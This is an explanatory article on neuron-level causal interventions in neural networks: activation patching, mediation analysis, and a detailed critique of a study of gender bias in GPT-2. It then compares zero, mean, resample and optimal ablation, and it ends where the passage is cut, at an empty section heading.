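# Causal interventions on individual neurons: method, use for fairness, and pitfalls

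## What it means to intervene on a neuron

In a neuron intervention, a researcher overwrites the values produced by one or a few internal units of an artificial neural network, lets the computation continue, and measures how the final output changes. This helps researchers find which parts of the network contribute to a given behaviour. In work on fairness, they use it to look for units that carry a social bias, sometimes with the aim of suppressing them. Much of this research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots.

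### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a sentence encoded as numbers, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input.

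Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, but activations change with the input. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same numbers as input, and its activations feed the next layer. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An intervention replaces a chosen neuron's activation partway through a forward pass. Everything before that neuron runs as usual, and whatever depends on it is computed using the substituted number.

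### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the final vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining and editing language models, points out that this additive structure lets researchers break a prediction down into contributions from individual components. Its equations leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector, so the breakdown is less simple in a working model than in the equations.

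A typical layer has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each token before the current one, uses these weights to mix information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In "The nurse said that", a head might carry information from *nurse* to *that*, the position from which the model predicts the next word. A head's output is a whole vector, so intervening on a head changes more at once and is less precise than intervening on a neuron.

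The second block is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the transformer's neurons in the strict sense. Some authors use the word more broadly. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history and survey of causal methods, counts any single coordinate of a layer's or block's output vector as a neuron.

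Models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe by three weight vectors. Two of them read from the residual stream and the third writes to it. If *x* is the normalised residual stream at some position, the activation *a* is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

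and the neuron adds the vector $a \, w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The first factor is the gate and the second is the content. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip below zero in between. (Gemma uses a similar function, GeLU, in its place.)

Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the content reading is 3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3. With the same gate reading and a content reading of −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. With a gate reading of −6, the activation is practically zero for any moderate content reading. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, also describes a neuron as one number multiplied by one fixed row of an output matrix.

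The formula also shows that replacing *a* with another value *a′* shifts the residual stream by $(a' - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$ at that point. The researcher can therefore only move the stream forward or backward along one fixed direction. How this shift affects the later layers depends on everything else in the stream, and the direct way to find out is to run them.

### Responding, decoding and changing

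Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron is related to gender. She could record its activation on many sentences and find that it is high whenever the sentence mentions a woman. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers have found candidate neurons for writing style in much this way. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over texts in each of two styles and kept the neurons whose averages clearly differed.

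She could instead train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the gender of the person mentioned from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain enough information to recover gender, but the network may not use that information. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared methods for ranking neurons by their relevance to a linguistic attribute and showed that the information a model encodes is not the same as the information it uses. They also objected to ranking neurons with a probe and then grading the ranking with the same probe, since a good score may reflect the quality of the probe rather than that of the ranking.

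A researcher can also change a neuron's activation and see whether the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses this step to distinguish intervention-based methods from observation-based ones. Recording and probing are observational and yield correlations, whereas changing the activation provides evidence about cause.

A small invented network shows how far apart the two can come. It scores loan applications from two inputs, income (in tens of thousands) and gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), and it has two hidden neurons. Neuron A simply copies the gender input. Neuron B computes income minus twice the gender input, with negative results set to zero. The final score is 0 × A + 1 × B. Here are four applicants:

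| Applicant | Income | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second woman | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| First man | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Second man | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A probe could predict gender from neuron A without error. Neuron B has an average activation of 4.5 for both women and men, so a search for correlations with gender would rank it last. When we intervene on the run for the first woman, setting A to 0 or to 1,000 leaves her score at 3. Setting B to 5, the value it takes for a man with her income, raises her score to 5. The whole penalty for being a woman therefore passes through B.

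A weight of exactly zero is artificial, but the same result can occur in real networks for other reasons. A later layer may cancel a strongly active feature, as Zhang and colleagues note, or the neuron may matter only for some other task. A language model trained on varied text could well need a neuron that tracks gender to choose pronouns, but not use it when rating a job applicant. An intervention therefore establishes an effect only for the inputs, output and neuron value that the researcher tested.

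### From brain lesions to mediation analysis

Neuroscience had the same problem long before. In the 19th century Paul Broca and Karl Wernicke inferred what a brain region does from what patients lost when it was damaged. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* cites a later case, the patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner and colleagues studied. After surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, he had severe difficulty forming new memories. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. Such evidence has the advantage of running from cause to effect, but the damage is not assigned at random, and a patient may have had small strokes or other impairments beforehand. The damage is also hard to delimit. According to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, re-examination of Broca's cases with high-resolution MRI found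 lesions that were larger, and lay closer to the middle of the brain, than he had described.

An ablation is a deliberate lesion, made by removing tissue to learn what it did. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits Newell with bringing the term to technical systems. Many machine learning researchers now use "ablation study" loosely, for almost any experiment that tests whether a design choice improves performance. Interpretability research still uses the term in an older sense, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) ties ablations directly to lesion studies. In an early example, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) knocked out single units and found that some mattered for classification overall, while others mattered only for one class of input.

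Intervening on a neuron is routine in an artificial network but very difficult in an animal. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that neuroscientists want to know how neurons carry the influence of a stimulus through to behaviour, yet typically record only a tiny proportion of them. An unrecorded neuron may be responsible for any correlation the recorded ones show, so the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. They ask for evidence that the activity accompanies the behaviour, that silencing the neurons abolishes it, that activating them produces it, and that no parallel stream carries the same activity. They concede that such experiments are generally not feasible in mammals.

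The word "mediation" in their title comes from a second tradition, in epidemiology and statistics. Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect travels through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. To isolate the indirect effect for one untreated patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give him as much aspirin as he would have taken if he were on it. But the doctor can't observe that amount without giving him the drug, which would make him a treated patient.

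*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people receive both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomising an intervention that blocks the mediator's effects does not separate the two effects either if the treatment and the mediator interact in causing the disease.

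This obstacle doesn't arise with a neural network. The researcher runs the network on "The nurse said that" and stores every activation, then does the same with "The man said that." She then runs the first sentence again, holding one neuron at the value it took on the second. This extra forward pass corresponds to the patient who goes without the drug and takes the aspirin anyway. The weights are the same each time, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) relates this to what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can observe the same unit under two different treatments. The problem doesn't apply to a network because the researcher can produce its output under any intervention she likes.

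The researcher still has to choose sentences that represent the behaviour she cares about. The third run also puts the network into a mixed state that perhaps no ordinary sentence would produce, so it is unclear how much the result reveals about the network's normal behaviour.

Mueller and colleagues date the start of the current causal work on networks to 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced neurons on or off in image generators and soon afterwards manipulated them in translation systems. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert* (2018) suggested that identifying the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender or race might help to mitigate social bias. Vig and colleagues then treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and scored each by its causal effect on gender bias. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising the approach, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms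 Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes causal mediation analysis as part of the standard toolbox for language models. Interpretability researchers usually call the procedure activation patching, or patching.

### Polysemantic neurons, and what counts as fair

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that is sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and single digits. Such neurons are common, and they make models harder to edit, because suppressing one to change how a model handles gender may also disturb how it handles numbers.

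Fairness covers two demands. Counterfactual fairness requires that a model's output not change when only a person's demographic attribute changes. A similar idea already appears in Pearl's paper, which quotes a 1996 American court ruling on employment discrimination. The central question in that case was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and all else had been equal. Group fairness requires that a model not treat groups unequally, for example by giving one of them lower scores on average.

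A model can meet one requirement and fail the other. In the invented loan network, women and men both average 4.5, so comparing group averages reveals no problem. Yet the first woman scores 3, while a man with the same income scores 5. The averages match only because the women in the sample earn just enough more to offset the penalty.

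## A complete measurement: gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues presented *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and later expanded it into a longer article. They studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is small and old, so the location of its gender neurons is now mostly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use. Three of the researchers worked with Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) to apply causal analysis to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. In work on steering models, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) intervened on neurons and found nonlinear effects that differed from neuron to neuron.

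### Choices before the first run

The behaviour here is a stereotyped guess about gender. "The nurse said that" doesn't specify the nurse's gender, but a language model may give *she* a much higher probability than *he* as the next word.

To measure this causally, a researcher needs a second input that differs in the relevant detail. Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with a word that specifies the person's gender, always against the stereotype, so *nurse* became *man* and *doctor* became *woman*. These pairs could be more closely matched. The swap also removes the occupation, so the activation of a neuron that responds to hospitals will change too. The sentences do line up word for word, because the researchers kept only professions that GPT-2 handles as a single token.

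For the outcome they used the ratio of two probabilities. If *u* is the prompt, then

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}$$

For *nurse*, this is the probability of *he* divided by that of *she*, and for *doctor* it is the reverse. A value below 1 means that the model gives the stereotypical pronoun the higher probability, and the researchers treat a value of exactly 1 as unbiased. In their example, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with *he* 3.1% of the time and *she* 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", it continues with *he* 31.5% of the time and *she* 2.4% of the time, a ratio of about 13.1.

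The study uses "neuron" in a broad sense, to mean a single coordinate of the vector that represents a word at a given layer. It includes layer 0, the embedding, which the model looks up for each token before any layer has run. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 coordinates, so the embedding and the 12 layers have 9,984 neurons in total. The study did not test the model's 36,864 MLP hidden units individually. Each coordinate adds up contributions from many hidden units, so a large effect at one coordinate doesn't point to any particular hidden unit.

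The coordinates are also not fully separate. When Vig and colleagues mapped the effects in the smallest GPT-2 model, they saw vertical stripes, where the same coordinate had a similar effect in successive layers. They compared this pattern with shuffled coordinates and concluded that the stripes in the higher layers are less likely to be accidental. The probable cause is the residual stream, which every layer adds to. A ranking may therefore count one signal several times as different "neurons".

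The last choice is the word position at which to intervene. In a four-token prompt, "neuron 300 in layer 5" has four activations, one for each token. The researchers intervened at the profession word. Each position in GPT-2 draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the two sentences differ only at the profession word, so any influence of the change must pass through the vectors there. Intervening at the later word *that* would instead test which units hold the information after attention heads have moved it there.

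The position also limits which layers can show an effect. At the profession word, a neuron in the final layer has exactly zero effect on the pronoun, because no later layer can use its output. Early layers are better placed to show an effect because all later layers can use their output.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the researcher switches the whole input. Write $y_{\text{null}}(u)$ for the ratio on the original sentence and $y_{\text{set}}(u)$ for the ratio after the word swap. For one prompt, the total effect is

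$$\mathrm{TE}(u) = \frac{y_{\text{set}}(u) - y_{\text{null}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} = \frac{y_{\text{set}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1$$

Vig and colleagues divide by the original ratio because it varies so much between prompts. For the nurse sentence they get 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The ratio of *he* to *she* has become roughly 94 times as large. (Anyone who keeps the unrounded ratios will get 93.8 instead, and the table below uses those.)

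Now let *z* be a neuron, with $z_{\text{null}}(u)$ its activation on the original sentence and $z_{\text{set}}(u)$ its activation after the swap. The indirect effect keeps the original sentence and gives only the neuron its new value:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

The direct effect does the opposite. It switches the sentence but holds the neuron at its original value:

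$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_u$ stands for the average over all prompts. The N in both names stands for "natural", because the neuron takes a value that it has on one of the two sentences. Averaging the total effect over all prompts gives its value for the whole dataset.

Here is the arithmetic for one neuron. The first two rows are the published example, and the probabilities in the last two are invented.

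| Sentence | Source of the neuron's value | *he* | *she* | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.138 | (baseline) |
| man | man | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | total: 93.8 |
| nurse | man | 3.5% | 21.9% | 0.160 | indirect: 0.15 |
| man | nurse | 31.0% | 2.5% | 12.4 | direct: 88.6 |

Setting this neuron to its *man* value in the nurse sentence raises the ratio by about 15%. That is small compared with a total effect of 93.8, but it would be a strong result for one neuron among ten thousand.

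The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to 88.8, about five less than the total effect. In a linear model, the sum would equal the total exactly. In GPT-2, which is far from linear, the two are equal only if the neuron makes the same difference to the ratio in both sentences. Vig and colleagues checked this condition for attention heads, found that it roughly held, and called the result surprising.

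### The experiment and its results

A single sentence is weak evidence, so the researchers combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. Each template is a short opening, such as "The [occupation] cried because" or "The [occupation] was promoted because". Each profession has crowdsourced ratings of how strongly people associate it with women or men and how much the word itself specifies a gender. The researchers excluded words that specify a gender by definition, such as *actress* and *policeman*, from the total-effect calculation.

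The researchers also tested the templates themselves by filling them with *woman* and *man*. With *woman*, *she* was 2.5 to 45.1 times as likely as *he*, depending on the template. With *man*, *he* was 3.0 to 55.4 times as likely as *she*. The right pronoun was always more likely, but the ratio could differ more than fifteenfold between two templates.

They ran five sizes of GPT-2 and, as a control, a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. The last column of the table is the sum of all neurons' indirect effects, each measured in a separate run.

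| Model | Parameters (millions) | Total effect | Sum of separate neuron effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 0.12 | |
| Distilled | 82 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| Extra-large | 1,558 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

The swap has little effect on the random network, so the effect in the trained models comes from training and not from the architecture or the arithmetic of the score. The largest model has by far the largest total effect, but the effect does not rise steadily with size among the other four. In each model, the effect tends to be larger for professions that people rate as more strongly gendered, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. This moderately supports the claim that GPT-2 has learned human stereotypes.

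The breakdown by gender needs more caution. Vig and colleagues report a total effect of 129.4 for female-stereotyped professions in GPT-2 small and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones, and suggest that stereotypes about women's jobs are stronger. These figures are hard to reconcile with the dataset, which lists 130 male-stereotyped professions and only 29 female-stereotyped ones. With those proportions, the overall average should be about 36, but it is 112.3. The average would be about right if the two labels were swapped, or if they referred to the gender of the inserted word. In either case, the large effects would belong to male-stereotyped jobs like *doctor*, which the researchers replaced with *woman*.

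The researchers ranked individual neurons by the effect of changing each one alone, then changed them together in growing groups, adding the next 96 in the ranking each time. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in layers 0 and 1. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect. The researchers concluded that gender bias is sparse, meaning that a small part of the network accounts for most of it.

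The set-up guarantees some of that sparsity. Replacing the entire embedding of *nurse* with that of *man* is the same as typing *man*, so those 768 coordinates, or 7.7% of the neurons, must reproduce the full effect in any network, trained or not. The experiment itself showed that roughly half as many neurons are enough, and that they aren't all in the embedding. When the researchers repeated the layer comparison on five more transformers, including BERT and XLNet, none had quite GPT-2's early-layer pattern of a strong effect in the embedding followed by a sharp drop. In Transformer-XL, the effects rose through the first third of the layers. The researchers write that they have no compelling theory to explain these differences.

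In the table, the neurons' joint effect far exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Changing all neurons together in GPT-2 small gives 112.3, which has to equal the total effect because the intervention recreates the *man* sentence, but the separate effects sum to only 4.0. In the extra-large model, the joint effect is 225.2 and the separate effects sum to 2.9. The researchers therefore call the neurons synergistic. Such a difference can arise whenever one neuron's effect depends on the state of others. A researcher who had measured neurons only one at a time would have accounted for very little of the behaviour.

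The results for attention heads were different, but they came from another test. The researchers used Winobias, a set of sentences about two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation *was caring* fits if *she* is the nurse, and *was screaming* fits if *she* is the farmer. The second input changed *she* to *he*, and the outcome was the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had the same effect as intervening on all of them, and in every model size the heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. The total effects ranged from 0.12 in the distilled model to 1.05 in the extra-large one. These are far smaller than the 112.3 for professions, but that doesn't show that one kind of bias is a hundred times worse, because the sentences and the outcomes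 differ.

### What the outcome measure leaves out

A more basic problem is that the total effect can count correct pronoun use as bias. Suppose a model had no gender bias about nurses, with a ratio of 1, and had a ratio of 13.1 for "The man said that". Its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1, even though it would only be using the correct pronoun for a man. The total effect therefore mixes the stereotype about nurses with ordinary knowledge of English, and a neuron can have a large indirect effect because it carries that knowledge. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020) objected that the paper had not defined bias or linked the treatment effect to it. This objection is serious for anyone who hopes to suppress the neurons found this way.

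The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. GPT-2 gives *she* a probability of 2.4% after "The man said that". If nothing else changed, a drop of about one percentage point, to 1.2%, would double the total effect from 93.8 to 188.7. A few such prompts can dominate an average over thousands. The effect also has no upper limit but can't fall below −1.

Adding the neurons' separate effects can also understate their joint effect, because changes to a ratio multiply. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, regardless of what the others did, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 131, for a joint effect of about 130. So some of the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 may come from the choice of scale.

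Taking the logarithm of the ratio helps with all of these problems. The result is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two candidate words. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in its case study of GPT-2. In the nurse example, the logit difference moves from −2.0 to 2.6, a shift of 4.6. Halving the probability of *she* after *man* would increase the shift only to 5.2, and the effects of the 100 imaginary neurons would add up exactly.

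Vig and colleagues also tried other measures. One rescales the two pronoun probabilities to sum to 1 and takes the distance between the two distributions. By that measure, the share of *he* rises from 12% after *nurse* to 93% after *man*, an effect of 0.81 on a scale that ends at 1. The alternatives made the effects look less sparse in absolute terms, but the same layers and heads stood out, and larger models still tended to have larger effects on the two-person sentences. The broad findings therefore don't seem to depend on using the ratio, although the reported effect sizes do.

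All these measures use only the probabilities of two words. In the nurse example, *he* and *she* together have about a quarter of the probability, and the measures leave out the rest. If an intervention damaged the model so badly that both pronouns became half as likely, their ratio would not change and the score would be zero.

The measurement also misses gender-neutral answers. The researchers tried to address this with a second experiment, which replaced the profession with *person* and measured the probability of *they*. The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four models from distilled to large, and the important neurons were spread across the layers. Of the 100 strongest in GPT-2 small, only about 30 came from the embedding and first layer. These results are hard to interpret because *they* may be plural. In "The accountant said that they", for example, it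 could well refer to the accountant's clients. It is also unclear what an unbiased model should do with *they*. Vig and colleagues mention three possibilities: all three pronouns could be equally likely, *they* could be as likely as *he* and *she* combined, or a model could use *they* for everyone whose pronouns it doesn't know.

The prompts are also narrow. Another of the NeurIPS referees pointed out that every template stops before the statement it introduces, so the experiment tests little more than the association between a noun and a pronoun. Verbs such as *cry* and *drive* may also carry stereotypes, and the analysis doesn't separate these out. The referee doubted that the same few components would matter in a sentence like "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home", where several associations conflict with the pronoun. The researchers accept much of this, writing that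 a limited set of constructed templates cannot cover all cases of gender bias and that results from English may not hold for other languages.

### Which run receives the new value

In patching, researchers usually call one input clean and the other altered, or corrupted. The model shows the behaviour on the clean input, and the altered input differs in the relevant detail. Noising means running the model on the clean input but giving the chosen unit its value from the altered one. Denoising means running the model on the altered input but giving the unit its value from the clean one.

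The gender study measures the shift towards the anti-stereotypical pronoun. "The man said that" shows this shift, so it is the clean input, and "The nurse said that" is the altered one. The indirect effect is measured by putting the neuron's value from the *man* run into the *nurse* run, so it is denoising. Someone who treated the stereotyped reply to *nurse* as the behaviour being measured would swap the labels and call the same computation noising. Stating which value went into which run is therefore safer than relying on the label.

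The name of the effect is also ambiguous. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl and call their quantity the natural indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a convention that goes back to Robins and Greenland. They call the same quantity the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for what noising measures. With the article's scaling, the noising effect of the neuron in the table is the total effect minus the direct effect, 93.8 − 88.6 = 5.2, while the denoising effect is 0.15. Two papers could therefore correctly report "natural indirect effects" for this neuron that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

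The direction of patching can change the ranking of heads as well as the numbers. Vig and colleagues compared the two measurements for attention heads on Winobias and found them close. A line fitted through the pairs of values had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each measurement on their gender-bias task, the rank correlation was 0.603, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a list of the most important heads for gender bias could look rather different if it came from running the *man* sentence and patching in values from *nurse*.

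## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

Vig and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on a matched sentence, which is one of several options. Suppose a neuron reads 4.0 on "The nurse said that", 3.0 on "The man said that" and 1.0 on average over ordinary text. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the outcome, say the logit difference between *she* and *he*. Three common interventions on the nurse sentence then give three results:

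| Replacement | New activation | Fall in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Average over ordinary text | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Value from the *man* sentence | 3.0 | 0.5 |

All three numbers are correct. The neuron contributes 2.0 in total, 1.5 more than it does on typical text, and 0.5 more than it does for *man*. A researcher can meaningfully ask how important the neuron is only after deciding what to compare its contribution with.

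### Zero and the mean

Zeroing an MLP neuron removes the vector it would have added to the residual stream, which is equivalent to deleting the neuron. It needs no second input and no data, and it suits questions about pruning a unit or permanently disabling it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zeroing as a deliberately aggressive removal test, so it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are completely removed.

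But zero is an arbitrary value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. The invented neuron normally adds 0.5 to the outcome, and training adjusted the later layers with that contribution present. Zeroing the neuron removes this usual 0.5 as well as the 1.5 specific to the nurse sentence, while mean ablation removes only the 1.5.

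Mean ablation therefore suits a researcher who wants to know what a unit contributes on a particular input beyond its usual level. The result can depend heavily on which inputs she averages over. Averaging over just the *nurse* and *man* sentences gives a mean of 3.5 instead of 1.0, and the measured effect of the ablation falls from 1.5 to 0.25. A narrow average preserves whatever its inputs have in common, so a neuron whose activation is 4.0 on every prompt in the set would seem to do nothing. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 5 for a neuron whose activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half.

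Zero ablation and mean ablation should have similar effects when a unit's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced language models' accuracy on grammar. The correlation between the two methods' accuracy drops was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were very near zero in the five models, but often differed significantly from zero in GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study describes its mean as an average over all units in all layers. If that average is almost zero, mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation, whatever the means of the individual units are.

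Mean ablation doesn't always give more stable results than zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tried both on neurons in reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. Mean ablation consistently produced more variable results, so the study used zero ablation. More stable results don't show that zero ablation measures the neurons' normal role any better.

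### A value from another input

Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input, so every inserted value is one the neuron has produced. It tests how much the output depends on the neuron carrying information about this input rather than another. If the invented neuron has an activation of 0 on one random text and 2 on another, the two replacements have effects of 2.0 and 1.0. Their average is 1.5, the same as for mean ablation, but only because the neuron's effect is linear. Later layers of a real network respond non-linearly, so the two methods can differ, and a single random draw is not very informative.

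A matched counterpart is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, recommend it over ablation in most situations. They take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with *Rome*. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates units that handle the language. Using "The Louvre is in" locates units that handle the landmark. The researcher decides which detail to change and holds the rest constant. (The guide also calls this "resample ablation", so the term alone doesn't reveal whether the other input was random or matched.)

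However, the swap cannot detect anything the two inputs share. In another of the guide's examples, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about the country each leads will reveal units that distinguish the two politicians, but miss units that lead the model to answer with a country. Likewise, the invented neuron's score of 0.5 shows only that little of its contribution distinguishes *nurse* from *man*. The neuron could still matter a lot for predicting a pronoun.

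Good counterparts can also be hard to write, because the two texts usually have to match token for token outside the changed detail. For a broad behaviour, there may be no suitable pair.

In the invented example the swap has the smallest effect of the three, but if the neuron had read −4.0 on *man*, the swap would have cost 4.0 and zeroing still only 2.0. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared the three replacements in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. For each of a set of tasks they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, replaced their activations and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind, in percentage points:

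| Kind of task | Counterpart | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The counterpart value did the most damage every time. Han and colleagues explain that it is "actively misleading", because it pushes the model towards the answer to the other problem. They had also chosen the neurons using a gradient-based estimate of the swap's effect, which favours the counterpart value in this comparison. Their main finding, that the neurons mattered more for tasks of the same kind than for others, held with all three replacements, but the size of the effect differed by up to a factor of eight.

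This disagreement can be informative. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) swapped and zeroed the same blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts that ask for a fact. They scored each intervention by the average squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice its normal variance. If swapping scores higher, the wrong content disrupts the output more than no content does, and they infer that the block carries information the task needs. If zeroing scores higher, later computation depends more on the block being there than on what it carries.

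Swapping in outputs from another prompt ranked the first MLP block first among 24 blocks, while zeroing outputs ranked it ninth. Replacing this block's output for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, *Yahoo*, from first place to 95th.

Guo and colleagues then varied the source prompts to find out what information the block carried. The swap scored 0.214 when the source prompt differed in both its subject and the kind of fact it asked for, 0.172 when only the kind of fact differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. So the block mainly carried information about the kind of fact at the position tested. These results are for whole blocks, and a single neuron may not follow the same pattern.

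### A learned constant

A replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information, or information that conflicts with the rest of the network's state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing and argue that a measure of importance should count only the deletion. They therefore replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

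$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\!\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction on input $X$, $M(X; a)$ is its prediction with the unit fixed at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The average is over the task's inputs. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the value by gradient descent.

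No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss than the learned constant, which is the constant that minimizes that loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do better. Using the activation from a random input amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average loss over such draws can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any loss beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, since the learned constant already removes all the information the activation carried about the input.

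Li and Janson measured the excess by ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with *John*. For the median component, the loss with the learned constant was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from random values. If they are right about spoofing, nearly nine-tenths of that component's apparent importance under zeroing was unrelated to the information it carried. Ranking components by their loss with the learned constant also gave a similar order to ranking them with matched counterparts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

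The method can miss a neuron's contribution when that contribution is constant. If the invented neuron's activation is 4.0 on every prompt in the task, the best constant is 4.0 and the neuron's measured importance is zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. The result therefore depends on how varied the prompts are. The definition doesn't require the constant to be a value the neuron normally takes, and Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain. Fitting a constant for each of thousands of neurons also takes far more computation than inserting zeros.

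### Noise and scaling

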